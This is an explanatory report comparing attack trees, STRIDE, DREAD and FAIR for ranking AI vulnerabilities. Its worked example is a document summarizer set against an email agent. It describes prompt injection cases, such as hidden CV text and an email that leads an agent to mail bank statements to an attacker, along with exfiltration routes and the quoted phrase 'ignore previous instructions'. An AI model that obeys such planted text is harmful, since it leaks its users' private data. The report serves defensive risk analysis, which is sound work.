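# How well attack trees, STRIDE and FAIR prioritize AI vulnerabilities by deployment context

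## What threat modeling has to decide

Threat modeling means working out what could go wrong with a system, who or what could cause it, and what to do about it, preferably before the system goes into use. Security engineers developed the practice for ordinary software and now also apply it to artificial intelligence. Their methods include attack trees, which break an attacker's goal into steps; STRIDE, a checklist of six types of threat; and FAIR, which turns estimates of frequency and damage into a yearly loss in money. Many teams also use published scores for individual software flaws. CVSS rates how severe a flaw is, and EPSS estimates the chance that attackers will use it within 30 days.

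Attack trees, STRIDE and FAIR all help a team that runs an AI system decide which of its many known weaknesses to fix, since it has the money and engineers to fix only some of them. OWASP (2026), an open project whose lists of common security flaws many developers work from, publishes a top ten for applications built on language models. According to SC Media, the 2026 list puts prompt injection first, sensitive information disclosure second and excessive agency (an AI system with more power to act than is safe) third. The other seven headings include poisoned training data, misinformation and runaway use of computing resources. Each heading can cover dozens of separate weaknesses in a real product. Fixes take engineering time, and many also remove something users want. A general list is a starting point, but the order that suits one company's product may be wrong for another's.

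### Vulnerability, threat and risk

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use to make a system do something its owner does not want. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also counts weak procedures and internal controls as vulnerabilities. A failure mode is any way a system can go wrong, with or without an attacker. A threat is a circumstance or event that could do harm through the system, and NIST includes accidents. In one NIST example, a server could go offline because of an outside attack, a malicious administrator, an honest mistake, a hardware fault or a power cut. AI systems also have their own failures that involve no attacker. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* lists users who mistake a confident wrong answer for expert judgment, and users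 who assume safeguards that do not exist.

Severity is how bad a weakness is in general, regardless of how likely anyone is to exploit it in a particular deployment. Risk is the likelihood and size of loss in a particular deployment over a stated period. NIST, however, ties severity to the harm an attack would do to a given organization and calls it context-dependent, whereas a basic CVSS rating is the same for everyone who runs the software. A reader who expects the NIST meaning will mistake a general rating for a judgment about their own system.

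NIST splits likelihood into two parts: the chance that someone starts an attack, and the chance that the attack, once started, does harm. It prescribes no formula for combining them with the size of the harm. The simplest one is

expected yearly loss = attempts per year × chance that an attempt does harm × average loss when it does.

Deployment context can change every term on the right. It consists of the facts about a particular use of an AI system that affect harm: its data, tools, permissions, users, exposure to outsiders and surrounding safeguards. A computer with no network connection gives outsiders few chances to start an attack. SQL injection is an attack that inserts malicious commands into a database query. In NIST's starkest example, an organization with no database management system has no risk from SQL injection, however much damage it does elsewhere.

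A mitigation is any change that lowers the likelihood or size of the loss. Microsoft's list for AI systems includes giving the model access only to the tools it needs, marking untrusted text, and asking a person to approve irreversible actions. These measures limit the damage when the model misbehaves, but they don't make the model itself reliable.

Microsoft also objects to multiplying likelihood by impact to set priorities. A behavior that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a product used worldwide, and calling it "unlikely" then becomes an excuse for ignoring severe harm. Microsoft would rank by impact alone and use likelihood to choose the response, with human review for rare, severe failures and automated controls for frequent ones. Part of this objection doesn't apply to a formula that counts events per year. One in a million is a rate per interaction,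 and at two billion interactions a day it comes to 2,000 events a day, which such a formula already includes. The objection is stronger for rare catastrophes, where the small probability is a poorly supported guess and multiplying it by impact gives a score that is no more reliable. Ranking by impact alone has a drawback too, since a team with thirty high-impact findings and time for five still has to order the thirty.

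### Weaknesses particular to AI

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a given text. An agent is a language model that can use tools to take actions, such as sending email or running code.

Prompt injection is text that a language model receives as data but follows as an instruction. Applications commonly put their own instructions and the material to be processed into a single prompt. A recruiter's system might tell the model to score a CV, and the CV might contain hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that programmers can stop SQL injection by forcing the database to treat user input as data, but a language model only predicts the next token and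 does not separate data from instructions. David C therefore thinks developers may never eliminate prompt injection and should work on reducing its likelihood and impact. OpenAI, quoted in Fortune (2025), similarly compares prompt injection to scams, which are also unlikely ever to go away entirely.

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model give outputs its safeguards are meant to block. People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, while in the prompt injections that worry companies most, the user is the victim and the attacker is a third party who wrote the web page or email. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, complains that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection, because they think of a chatbot embarrassing its maker with a recipe for napalm and don't see that as their problem.

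In data poisoning, an attacker controls part of the data from which a model learns. NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, calls such attacks difficult to mount in practice but records a few. Attackers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter in their favor, and Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot in 2016 after hostile users had interacted with it for less than a day. Both systems kept learning from what outsiders sent them, so it is worth establishing early whether a deployed system does this.

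Model extraction means sending a model many queries and using the answers to work out its design or parameters, the learned numbers that determine its behavior. According to NIST, attackers can't extract an exact copy, and they aim for a substitute that performs about as well. This threat matters more to a company that builds models than to a firm that rents one, which has little to lose if someone copies it. *Focus on high priority threats*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, points out that much academic work on language model security has concentrated on model theft. Preventing theft is a priority for companies that build models, but perhaps a lesser one than preventing a model from helping someone plan a mass shooting.

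### One weakness in two deployments

Suppose a company uses the same language model, with the same weakness to prompt injection, in two places. Deployment A is an internal tool that summarizes files employees pick. Deployment B is an email agent that reads an employee's incoming mail and can reply without waiting for approval.

| | A: document summarizer | B: email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Text the model reads | Files in the company's own store | Mail from anyone who has the address |
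| Data within reach | The file the employee picked | The whole mailbox |
| Tools | None | Mailbox search, sending messages |
| Where the output goes | The employee's screen, as plain text | Any email address |

The team should deal with B first. An attacker can reach the agent just by sending it an email. In OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), a user asks an agent to handle the overnight mail, one message contains misleading text, and the agent finds the user's bank statements and sends them to the attacker. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) opens with almost the same product, a hypothetical "Email-Bot". David C's rule for estimating the possible damage is to imagine the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Ordinary login checks are little help, because the agent sends from the employee's own account. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise*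 (2026) makes the general point that a valid credential does not establish which actions the agent has authority to take.

In A, the attacker must first get text into a company file, and then an employee must choose that file. The result is a misleading summary, which can do harm, as the CV example shows, but sends nothing back to the attacker. B is also more dangerous by Willison's test for agents, in which the dangerous combination is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. B has all three. A has access to private data but no way to send information out, and it is exposed to untrusted content only when an outside document gets into the store.

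A's safety depends on details that a product team could quickly change. Willison notes that loading an image, or showing a link for the user to click, can send stolen data to an attacker, so a summarizer that displays web images is closer to B. The two deployments can also connect. If an employee emails A's summary to a colleague whose inbox B manages, text from a poisoned file reaches an agent that can act on it. Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), in *Threat Modeling for AI*, count such chains among the main difficulties of threat modeling, because the weaknesses that combine may be in different systems, some of which the defender can't see.

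A method that rates only the weakness must give A and B the same score, because they share it. To score them differently, the method must also use the facts in the table.

### Four tests of a method

A method can "work" by helping a team find threats, rank them, put calibrated numbers on them, or choose better fixes. It may succeed at one of these and fail at the others.

Finding threats comes before ranking them. The Shostack + Friends Blog warns that teams looking only for high-priority threats tend to list whatever comes to mind first and stop once the budget for fixes seems full. They then don't go back to the threats they passed over. The usual measures of finding are precision, the share of listed threats that are real, and recall, the share of real threats that made the list. Low precision wastes the team's time, while low recall leaves the team exposed to threats it doesn't know about.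 Suppose a system has 20 real threats, and an analyst lists 25 items, of which 15 are real. Precision is 15 out of 25, or 60%, and recall is 15 out of 20, or 75%.

Controlled experiments can measure both by giving many analysts the same system and comparing their lists with an expert reference list. But nobody has a complete inventory of the threats to a real system, so an analyst who finds a threat the experts missed loses marks. Attacks on working AI systems can confirm that a threat is real, and incident records can reveal threats that everyone overlooked.

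The best evidence for judging a ranking is a record of what attackers later did, which an evaluator can compare with the order the method gave beforehand. Precision and recall apply again, this time to the top of the list. Precision is the share of weaknesses chosen for fixing that attackers used, and recall is the share of weaknesses attackers used that had been chosen for fixing. Where no such record exists, researchers can at least check for consistency. NIST's guide distinguishes reproducibility, whether different experts get the same result from the same data, from repeatability, whether a later assessment follows the same approach closely enough to allow comparison. If two analysts rank the same threats in very different orders, at least one of them is wrong, but both may be wrong even when they agree.

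Surveys of practitioners are weaker evidence on ranking because they record what people fear. Incident counts, by contrast, may be too low because victims may not notice an attack or may not disclose it. The two kinds of evidence can differ. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that in OWASP's 2026 work, practitioners' fears closely matched recorded incidents for sensitive information disclosure but not for prompt injection.

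Probability estimates are calibrated when they match how often the events happen. If a team gives each of 40 weaknesses a 10% chance of exploitation within a year, its estimates are calibrated if attackers exploit four of them and three times too low if attackers exploit twelve. A method can rank weaknesses correctly without being calibrated. Where the true chances are 1%, 2% and 4%, a method that gives 10%, 20% and 40% ranks them correctly but overstates each one tenfold. A method that gives every weakness the average rate is calibrated but cannot rank them. A team can use inflated numbers to choose what to fix next, but it needs calibrated ones to decide whether a fix is worth $200,000.

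Checking calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes. For ordinary software flaws, exploitation records provide those outcomes. Researchers can also test experts on quantities whose true values the researchers know. But no single organization will ever collect enough outcomes to check forecasts of an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance per year.

Even a correct ranking of risks with calibrated numbers may lead a company to buy the wrong fix, because the biggest risk is not always the one that money reduces most. Suppose one weakness costs a company an expected $500,000 a year, and the only available fix costs $100,000 a year and prevents a tenth of that loss, or $50,000. Another weakness costs an expected $80,000 a year, and a $5,000 change to permissions prevents nine-tenths of that loss, or $72,000.

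This problem is acute for prompt injection in deployment B, because no complete fix exists and the partial ones differ widely in how much they limit the agent's usefulness. The team could filter incoming mail for suspicious text, which users would hardly notice. It could require approval for every outgoing message, which would defeat much of the purpose of using an agent. Or it could follow David C's recommendation and limit a model reading a stranger's text to the privileges the company would give that stranger.

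Tests on working systems bear most directly on this choice, because researchers can run the same attacks with and without each mitigation. These tests overstate how well a mitigation works when the attacks stay fixed, because attackers who meet a defense change their timing, target, resources or method, which NIST's guide calls threat shifting. A filter that blocks the phrase "ignore previous instructions" stops only one of an unlimited number of wordings. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks now look more like social engineering, the manipulation of people by deceit, than like crude commands. Records from live systems have a different flaw. When a team fixes a weakness and no attack follows, the fix may have worked, or attackers may never have been interested.

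## How attack trees, STRIDE and FAIR work

To choose between fixes, a team needs to describe how harm could happen and estimate how likely and how severe it would be. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, call these two tasks scenario building and risk estimation. They argue that estimates alone give an incomplete picture of risk and that scenarios alone aren't enough to settle a trade-off. STRIDE helps only with building scenarios. FAIR mainly estimates risk, starting from a scenario the analyst has already described. Attack trees can do both if someone adds numbers to them.

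### Attack trees

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier popularized attack trees in a December 1999 magazine article. According to *Foundations of Attack Trees*, the idea is older and has a forerunner in fault trees, which engineers use to work out how small failures combine into large ones.

To build an attack tree, an analyst writes the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it underneath, then keeps breaking those down until each step is simple enough to judge on its own. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of opening a safe. An attacker can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open or arrange for a faulty installation. Any one of these is enough, so they meet at an OR node. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop, which requires both listening to a conversation and getting the owner to say the combination during it, so those two steps meet at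 an AND node.

The analyst gives a value to each step at the bottom of the tree, called a leaf, and works upward. If the values are costs to the attacker, an AND node costs the sum of its steps and an OR node costs as much as its cheapest option. In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the owner paid that person more, so that the bribe rose to $80,000, the cheapest attack would be hiring thugs to threaten the person, for $60,000. An analyst who considered only the bribe would overestimate how much the higher pay helps.

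The branches that matter depend on the attacker. Schneier notes that bored graduate students seldom use bribery or blackmail, while organized criminals will risk prison. Drawing the tree can also show a team that it is worrying about the wrong attack. Users of PGP, an email encryption program, worried about key length, but Schneier's tree for PGP contains many easier attacks, such as recording what the victim types.

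The values can also be probabilities. If A and B are two steps and neither affects the other's chance of success, then

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B).

The subtraction in the OR formula is there because adding the two probabilities counts the cases where both steps succeed twice.

*MATRA* (2026), a threat modeling method for AI agents, adapts the procedure. The analyst starts from a harmful outcome, works out what the attacker must achieve to cause it, picks techniques from public lists such as OWASP's, and then searches the system's diagram for the places where an attacker could apply each technique. For the email agent in deployment B, the result might look like this, with illustrative probabilities for a single hostile email:

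- **Goal:** a stranger obtains private mail from the employee's mailbox (AND)
  - The agent follows instructions in the stranger's email: 0.1
  - The data leaves the company (OR): 0.5
    - The agent sends it in a new message: 0.375
    - The agent includes it in a reply to the stranger: 0.2

The OR node has a probability of 0.375 + 0.2 − 0.075 = 0.5, so the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, or one email in twenty.

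Deployment A, the document summarizer, can't send anything out, so the step in which data leaves is impossible. That makes the AND node above it impossible too, so data theft drops out of A's tree. The attacker can still aim for a misleading summary. Suppose the model follows hostile text in a file 30% of the time in A, but does so less often in B because the team marks incoming mail as untrusted.

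An attack tree scored by probability alone therefore ranks A first, at 0.3 per attempt against 0.05 for B. A tree scored by the attacker's cost ranks B first, because B's email costs almost nothing to send, while A requires getting a file into a company's store, which takes some effort. Neither score includes the number of attempts or the damage.

### What the probability formulas assume

Multiplying 0.1 by 0.5 is always correct if 0.5 is the chance that data leaves once the injection has worked. It may be wrong if someone measured the 0.5 separately, on emails unrelated to successful injections. Without knowing how the two steps are related, an analyst can say only that the chance of both is between 0 and 0.1. Analysts need tests on working systems to learn whether the defenses of real AI systems fail together and how much an attacker gains by trying repeatedly.

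The OR formula also assumes that the attacker tries both routes. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) points out that an attacker can raise the chance of success by attempting steps that would be redundant if every step were certain to work, although each extra attempt takes resources. In B, the extra attempt takes one more sentence in the email. An attacker who had to choose a single route would pick the better one, and the chance that data leaves would be 0.375.

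Shared steps cause a subtler error. Suppose the analyst draws the two exit routes as two complete attacks, each beginning with the same injection. Their probabilities are 0.1 × 0.375 = 0.0375 and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and the OR formula combines them to about 0.057. The correct answer is still 0.05, and the result is too high because the formula treats one injection as two independent events. *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2021) explains that any procedure that works upward node by node can make this mistake, because at each node it uses only values from the nodes below it. The paper also proves that calculating such values correctly for trees with shared steps is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large tree.

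A team whose attack tree has a dozen leaves can avoid counting a shared step twice by drawing it once. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2022) shows that the simple upward calculation still works for values where counting a step twice doesn't change the result. The simplest example is marking each step as possible or impossible.

Finding values for the leaves is harder in practice. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) builds a tree for an attacker who wants to interfere with medical procedures through a system based on a language model. Prompt injection is one of its five main branches. For direct and indirect injection, the paper picks one flaw each from a public database of software vulnerabilities and uses the exploitability part of its CVSS score. These values are easy to trace, but they describe flaws in other products, so deployment context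 affects the shape of the tree much more than the values on its leaves.

### STRIDE

*The threats to our products*, a memo by Kohnfelder and Garg dated April 1, 1999, set out STRIDE for Microsoft's product teams. Adam Shostack, who later ran threat modeling for Microsoft's software development process, recalls in *20 Years of STRIDE* that the memo appeared in an internal journal and stayed out of public view for more than a decade.

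Each of the six threats violates a property that a secure system should have. The pairs of threats and properties in the table come from *STRIDE chart* (Shostack, 2007), and the examples apply them to deployment B.

| Threat | Property that fails | Example in B |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A stranger writes under a colleague's name |
| Tampering | Integrity | Injected text makes the agent change a price in a quotation |
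| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | An employee denies having told the agent to send a message, and no log can settle it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | The agent sends bank statements to a stranger |
| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of long emails uses up the agent's computing budget |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | A stranger gains the employee's power to send mail |

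STRIDE has no separate category for prompt injection, but elevation of privilege covers a similar attack. Under that category, Kohnfelder and Garg's 1999 memo lists "running untrusted data as native code in a trusted process," by which they meant attacks that overflow a program's memory. Prompt injection works in much the same way, except that the untrusted data is English text, such as an email containing instructions that a language model follows.

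The usual procedure, described by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, in *Threat Modeling*, begins with a data-flow diagram. The diagram has four kinds of element: processes (running programs), data stores, data flows between them, and interactors, which are the people and outside systems at the edges. The team then draws trust boundaries, lines between parts of the system that do and don't trust each other. Next it goes through the elements and considers a fixed set of threats for each:

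- for a process, all six;
- for a data flow or a data store, tampering, information disclosure and denial of service;
- for an interactor, spoofing and repudiation.

For each threat the team looks for a way to mitigate it, and repeats the exercise until it is comfortable with what remains.

Microsoft adopted this routine because most of the people doing the work were not security experts. Shostack writes in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* that earlier teams had relied on brainstorming, which gave incomplete results that were hard to repeat, and that telling engineers to "think like an attacker" meant nothing to many of them. The sets of threats came from an analysis of flaws in ordinary software, mostly the kind Microsoft issues updates for, and Shostack does not claim that the sets suit every system.

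The diagram rules can reveal a threat before anyone uses the checklist. Hernan and colleagues tell analysts to distrust any data that has no source in the diagram, and to show who writes to each store and through what program. A first sketch of deployment A might show only an employee, a summarizer and a file store. The analyst must then ask who puts files in the store. If suppliers and job applicants are among them, strangers can reach A.

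Under these rules, A has two interactors (the employee and the authors of files), two processes (an upload service and the summarizer), one store and five data flows, which gives 4 + 12 + 3 + 15 = 34 threats to consider. B has two interactors (an employee and outside correspondents), two processes (a mail server and the agent), one store (the mailbox) and six data flows, which gives 37. The totals are almost the same, and drawing either system in more detail would raise its total without changing the danger.

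STRIDE produces an unranked list of threats. The 1999 memo describes identifying threats as only the first step. Hernan and colleagues do set priorities in their worked example. They give more attention to files that salespeople send over the internet to a company server than to data passing between two programs inside the same trust boundary, because the first flow is more exposed. This is sensible, but it relies on the analysts' judgment rather than the checklist. Shostack notes that a vendor selling software to many customers can hardly estimate attackers' abilities and motives for all of them, because these vary from one deployment to another. A company that sells one model to the owners of both A and B has the same difficulty.

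### Ranking the list with DREAD

Microsoft's early answer to the missing ranking was DREAD. In the guide by Meier, Mackman and colleagues (2003), *Threat Modeling*, the simplest rating multiplies probability by damage, each on a scale from 1 to 10. The guide's complaint about such ratings is that team members usually don't agree on them. DREAD was meant to help by splitting the judgment into five questions:

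- **Damage potential:** how great would the damage be?
- **Reproducibility:** how easily can an attacker repeat the attack?
- **Exploitability:** how easy is it to launch?
- **Affected users:** roughly what share of users would it affect?
- **Discoverability:** how easy is the weakness to find?

The team scores each answer from 1 to 3 and adds up the scores. A total of 12 to 15 is high risk, 8 to 11 is medium and 5 to 7 is low. In the guide's example, stealing login details by monitoring a network scores 12 and SQL injection scores 14, so both are high risk.

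Prompt injection in deployment B might score 2 for damage, since it leaks sensitive information, 2 for reproducibility, and 3 each for exploitability, affected users and discoverability, for a total of 13. In A it might score 1 for damage, 2 each for reproducibility, exploitability and affected users, and 3 for discoverability, for a total of 10. DREAD therefore rates the risk high in B and medium in A. But the totals can't show how far apart the two risks are, because no total can be more than three times another.

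Adding the ratings also gives odd results at the extremes. The guide gives its lowest damage rating to "leaking trivial information." Such a leak totals 13 if it scores 3 on the other four questions, the same as B. Multiplying the ratings would let very low damage pull the whole score down.

The 2003 guide describes every level of DREAD's scales. For instance, an exploitability score of 3 means that a novice programmer could carry out the attack in a short time. Shostack is therefore a little unfair to the guide when he objects that DREAD adds up numbers without defining their scales, which makes a judgment look like a calculation. But the guide doesn't explain why one point of discoverability should make up for one point of damage.

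### FAIR

Jack Jones, a security executive, devised FAIR. The Open Group, a standards consortium, first published FAIR's taxonomy of risk factors in January 2009, and the second edition of Freund and Jones's *Measuring and Managing Information Risk* appeared in 2025. The *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT) Standard* from the Open Group defines risk as "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss." In its simplest form, the calculation multiplies the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt causes harm and the size of the loss, like the formula for expected yearly loss given earlier.

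The Open Group's *Risk Analysis (O-RA) Standard* divides the work into five stages.

The analyst describes the loss by naming who bears it, what they could lose, who might cause it and how. The Open Group warns against mixing theft of data, corruption of data and outages in one analysis, because their costs differ so much. For B, the scenario might be a stranger using an email to make the agent send out private mail. A stranger making the agent send a colleague false payment instructions would need a separate analysis.

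**In FAIR, the analyst estimates how often a threat event will happen.** A threat event is an attempted attack, whether or not it succeeds. The analyst can estimate the number of attempts directly or multiply the number of contacts by the chance that a contact leads to an attempt. If B receives 20,000 emails a year from strangers and 0.5% contain an attack, B faces 100 attempts a year.

FAIR calls the chance that an attempt becomes a loss "vulnerability." The Open Group also accepts "susceptibility," which avoids confusion with vulnerability in the sense of a weakness. Analysts can estimate this chance by dividing past losses by past attempts, or by placing the attackers' capability and the strength of the defenses on a common percentile scale and working out how often capability exceeds strength. The first method seems more natural for a language model, since a team can send it a few hundred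 hostile emails and count how many succeed.

**The analyst estimates the size of the loss.** Primary losses follow directly from the event, such as staff time spent responding to it. Secondary losses come from other people's reactions, such as lawsuits, fines and departing customers, and may not happen. If a leak from B costs $20,000 to deal with and has a 30% chance of causing $100,000 in secondary losses, the average loss is $20,000 + 0.3 × $100,000 = $50,000.

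FAIR analysts enter each estimate as a range with a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum. They should be 90% sure that the true value lies within the range. To test this, The Open Group recommends that analysts imagine choosing between two bets. One pays $1,000 if the true value falls inside the range, and the other pays $1,000 if a wheel that is 90% black stops on black. An analyst who prefers the wheel is less than 90% sure and should widen the range.

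A computer then runs a Monte Carlo simulation. In each trial, it draws a value from every range and calculates a year's loss. After thousands of trials, the analyst has the average and spread of annual losses, and can say, for example, that losses exceed $1 million in one year out of ten.

To model fixes, The Open Group sorts controls by the input they change. In B, accepting mail only from known senders would reduce contact with attackers. A visible threat of prosecution might deter some attackers. Marking untrusted text and restricting where the agent can send mail both reduce the chance that an attempt becomes a loss. An alarm that halts the agent after one suspicious message limits the size of the loss.

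Experts usually estimate the inputs. *MAGIC* (Battaglioni, Rafaiani and colleagues, 2022) criticizes the method for this, because reliable records of specific kinds of incident are scarce and the estimates become subjective. Experiments can test how accurate such estimates are.

### A and B in dollars

The table applies the FAIR calculation to both deployments and to two possible fixes for B. All the inputs are illustrative.

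| | Attempts a year | Chance the model follows the text | Chance data can leave | Loss per success | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: document summarizer | 5 | 0.3 | not needed | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| B: email agent | 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| B with injection success halved | 100 | 0.05 | 0.5 | $50,000 | $125,000 |
| B with sending restricted | 100 | 0.1 | 0.02 | $50,000 | $10,000 |

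An attempt is one-sixth as likely to succeed in B, but B's expected loss is about 83 times as high because B faces 20 times as many attempts and each success costs 25 times as much. A team that compared the two deployments only by how well the model resists injection would start with the one that has the lower expected loss.

The two fixes also differ widely in value. Halving injection success would be a real achievement for the people training the model, and it would save $125,000 a year. Restricting the agent to approved recipients would save $240,000 a year without changing the model. To save as much through training alone, the team would have to cut injection success from 0.1 to 0.004. DREAD would hardly separate the two fixes, because each might take one point off B's score, leaving it at 12, which is still high.

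The savings from the two fixes can't be added together, either. Once the team has restricted sending, halving injection success saves only another $5,000 a year, by reducing the expected loss from $10,000 to $5,000. A team that valued the fixes separately and added the results would count $365,000 in annual savings against an expected loss of $250,000.

### When the ranking would flip

Since the inputs are guesses, a team should check how large an error in each one would change the decision. B falls below A only if it faces fewer than 1.2 attempts a year instead of the estimated 100, or if each success costs less than $600 instead of the estimated $50,000. Errors that large are unlikely for a mailbox that anyone can write to.

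An error in A's loss per success is more likely to change the ranking. A has 1.5 successful attacks a year, so it ranks above B if a misleading summary costs more than about $167,000. A loss that large is far-fetched for a summary of a CV, but not if managers rely on the summarizer before signing large contracts.

The choice of fix depends on the 0.02 chance that data can still leave after the team restricts sending. If the true chance is above 0.25, halving injection success is the better fix. The chance could be higher than 0.02 because attackers may find other ways to get data out, such as an image that loads from their server or an approved recipient whose account they control. Restricting sending saves $115,000 a year more than halving injection success, so it also stops being the better choice if it costs the company more than that in extra lost work.

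Several inputs may be wrong at once, so varying one at a time has its limits. Suppose the team is 90% sure that B will face between 20 and 500 attempts a year, that a success in B costs between $10,000 and $250,000, and that a success in A costs between $200 and $20,000. Suppose also that each follows a log-normal distribution, in which most values are modest and a few are very large. The Open Group suggests this distribution for losses that have a small chance of being huge. With the other inputs fixed, B's expected loss has a 90% range of about $26,000 to $2.4 million. A ranks above B in only about one trial in 80, so the order for dealing with them is fairly reliable.

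After the team restricts sending in B, A ranks above B in about 27% of trials. The same uncertainty hardly affects the first decision but makes the next one nearly a judgment call.

The simulation also corrects an error in the simple calculation, which used the middle values of B's ranges, 100 attempts and $50,000, to get $250,000 a year. A few very bad trials raise the average over all trials to about $650,000, and a team needs that average to decide how much to spend on protection.

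The Open Group's standards assume that the factors are independent, which conflicts with their statement that people are more likely to attack something they think is valuable. Suppose a mailbox is equally likely to be a valuable one, with 150 attempts a year and $75,000 lost per success, or a less valuable one, with 50 attempts and $25,000. The averages are still 100 attempts and $50,000, but the expected loss is $312,500, a quarter more than the $250,000 the simple formula gives. Touzet and colleagues say that published work on AI risk tends to neglect such dependencies.

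### Context, missing branches and wrong inputs

Deployment context enters STRIDE only through the diagram. B's diagram shows mail from strangers coming in and mail going out, but the checklist has no place for how often strangers attack or how much loss a leak would cause. In an attack tree, context determines which branches exist and any values the analyst assigns to the leaves. In DREAD, it enters through the raters' answers to the five questions. Of these methods, only FAIR has separate inputs for attempts, success and loss in a particular deployment, so it needs the most information.

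If the inputs are right and the analyst has handled the dependencies, the arithmetic gives the right expected loss, but anything missing from the scenario counts as zero. A team that forgets about web images when it draws B's tree will calculate a low chance that data can leave, and running more simulations won't correct the error. Schneier advises handing a finished tree to someone else to add what the first person missed, and repeating this for months if necessary, but concedes that everyone may still miss an attack. Hernan and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in STRIDE, which is that even if every component is safe from a threat on its own, nobody can yet show that the components are safe once they are connected.

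None of this shows that people using the methods find the right threats or supply good numbers. Hernan and colleagues wrote that there were no well-established ways to measure a threat model's quality. When a reviewer asked Shostack for evidence that Microsoft's approach was the right one, Shostack replied that he claimed only that it was useful.

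## Experiments on how well analysts find and rank threats

Researchers have since tried to measure what Shostack left open. Mostly, they had students or engineers list the threats to a system, then graded the lists using their own expert judgment. None of them checked which weaknesses attackers later used. Most of the experiments test only whether people find threats. Ranking comes up mainly in two industrial case studies, partly as a side result.

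### Students using STRIDE

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 master's students apply STRIDE to a newspaper publisher's system for producing and selling digital editions. In the first two years of the study, 41 students worked in ten teams. They had three lectures, a four-hour lab session and about ten days to finish at home. Each team drew a data-flow diagram and searched it for threats using a published catalog.

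Two of the researchers decided which catalog entries applied to the system, then marked the teams' reports independently and settled the few disagreements by discussion. Average precision was 81% and average recall was 36%. At those rates, a team analyzing a system with 20 real threats would list nine threats, seven of them real, and miss the other 13. The teams found 1.8 correct threats per hour of searching, or 0.9 per hour including the time spent writing them up.

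The best team found 53 of 55 applicable threats, and the worst found 8 of 60. Teams that spent more hours did not find more threats. The students rated the steps of STRIDE as easy or of normal difficulty, and they seemed unaware of how much they had missed. Teams that considered the search harder tended to do better at it.

Even the 36% may be too high, because Scandariato and colleagues measured recall against the catalog. Missing a threat that wasn't in the catalog could not lower anyone's score. A team analyzing the email agent in deployment B could find every applicable entry in a catalog written before language models and still overlook prompt injection.

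In the third year, 16 students in four teams added login and access controls to the publisher's system before analyzing it. Their diagrams averaged 47 elements instead of 14. Precision was 76%, recall was 31%, and the teams found only 0.5 correct threats per hour. Only one expert marked these reports.

The third-year teams also wrote security requirements before and after using STRIDE, which gives rare evidence of whether the method leads to better fixes. Beforehand, every team assumed that the system would somehow know who its users were. Afterward, they asked for hard-to-guess passwords, expiring sessions and monitoring of suspicious logins. But there was no comparison group, so the requirements might have improved because the teams took a second look at the same system, not because they used STRIDE.

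### Two ways to search a diagram

The students in that study used STRIDE per element, considering each part of the diagram separately. In STRIDE per interaction, the analyst considers each exchange between parts, such as a sensor sending a reading to a control unit. An earlier experiment with 110 students compared the two. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) reports that precision in the earlier experiment was 62% per element and 58% per interaction, not a significant difference.

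Mbaka and Tuma repeated the comparison with 45 students, nearly all working in pairs, who analyzed a home monitoring system. Precision was 40% for the per-element variant and 43% for the per-interaction variant, again with no significant difference. They also tested whether the two variants' precision was within five percentage points of each other, but could not confirm that it was. Individual teams scored from 0% to 87%. With only 22 teams and such scattered scores, the true difference could easily be 20 points in either direction.

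The replication did not measure recall. Mbaka and Tuma write that recall in the original experiment differed significantly between the variants, but *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) reports no significant difference.

Precision fell from about 60% in the first experiment to about 40% in the second, a much larger difference than the gap between the variants in either experiment. The second group of students had about half as much time and worked in smaller teams. Marking also mattered, because Mbaka and Tuma rejected any threat without a description, even if its category and location were right. They accepted seven of the 70 threats that one pair submitted. A precision figure for STRIDE is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the experimental conditions and marking rules.

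### Rating assets before looking for threats

The 2019 study by Tuma and colleagues is more directly relevant to prioritization. It compares STRIDE with eSTRIDE, an extended version that several of the researchers had devised. A team using STRIDE finds threats and then rates them. A team using eSTRIDE first lists the system's assets and rates how much the confidentiality, integrity and availability of each one matter. It then traces each asset with at least one high rating from source to destination, and considers only threats to the properties it rated high. It also notes existing defenses and skips the threats they already stop.

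For deployment B, the team might rate the mailbox's confidentiality high and trace private mail from the mailbox, through the agent, to outgoing messages. If it had rated availability low, it would ignore floods of long emails. These ratings bring some of the deployment context into the diagram before the search starts, but a wrong rating could hide a whole class of threats.

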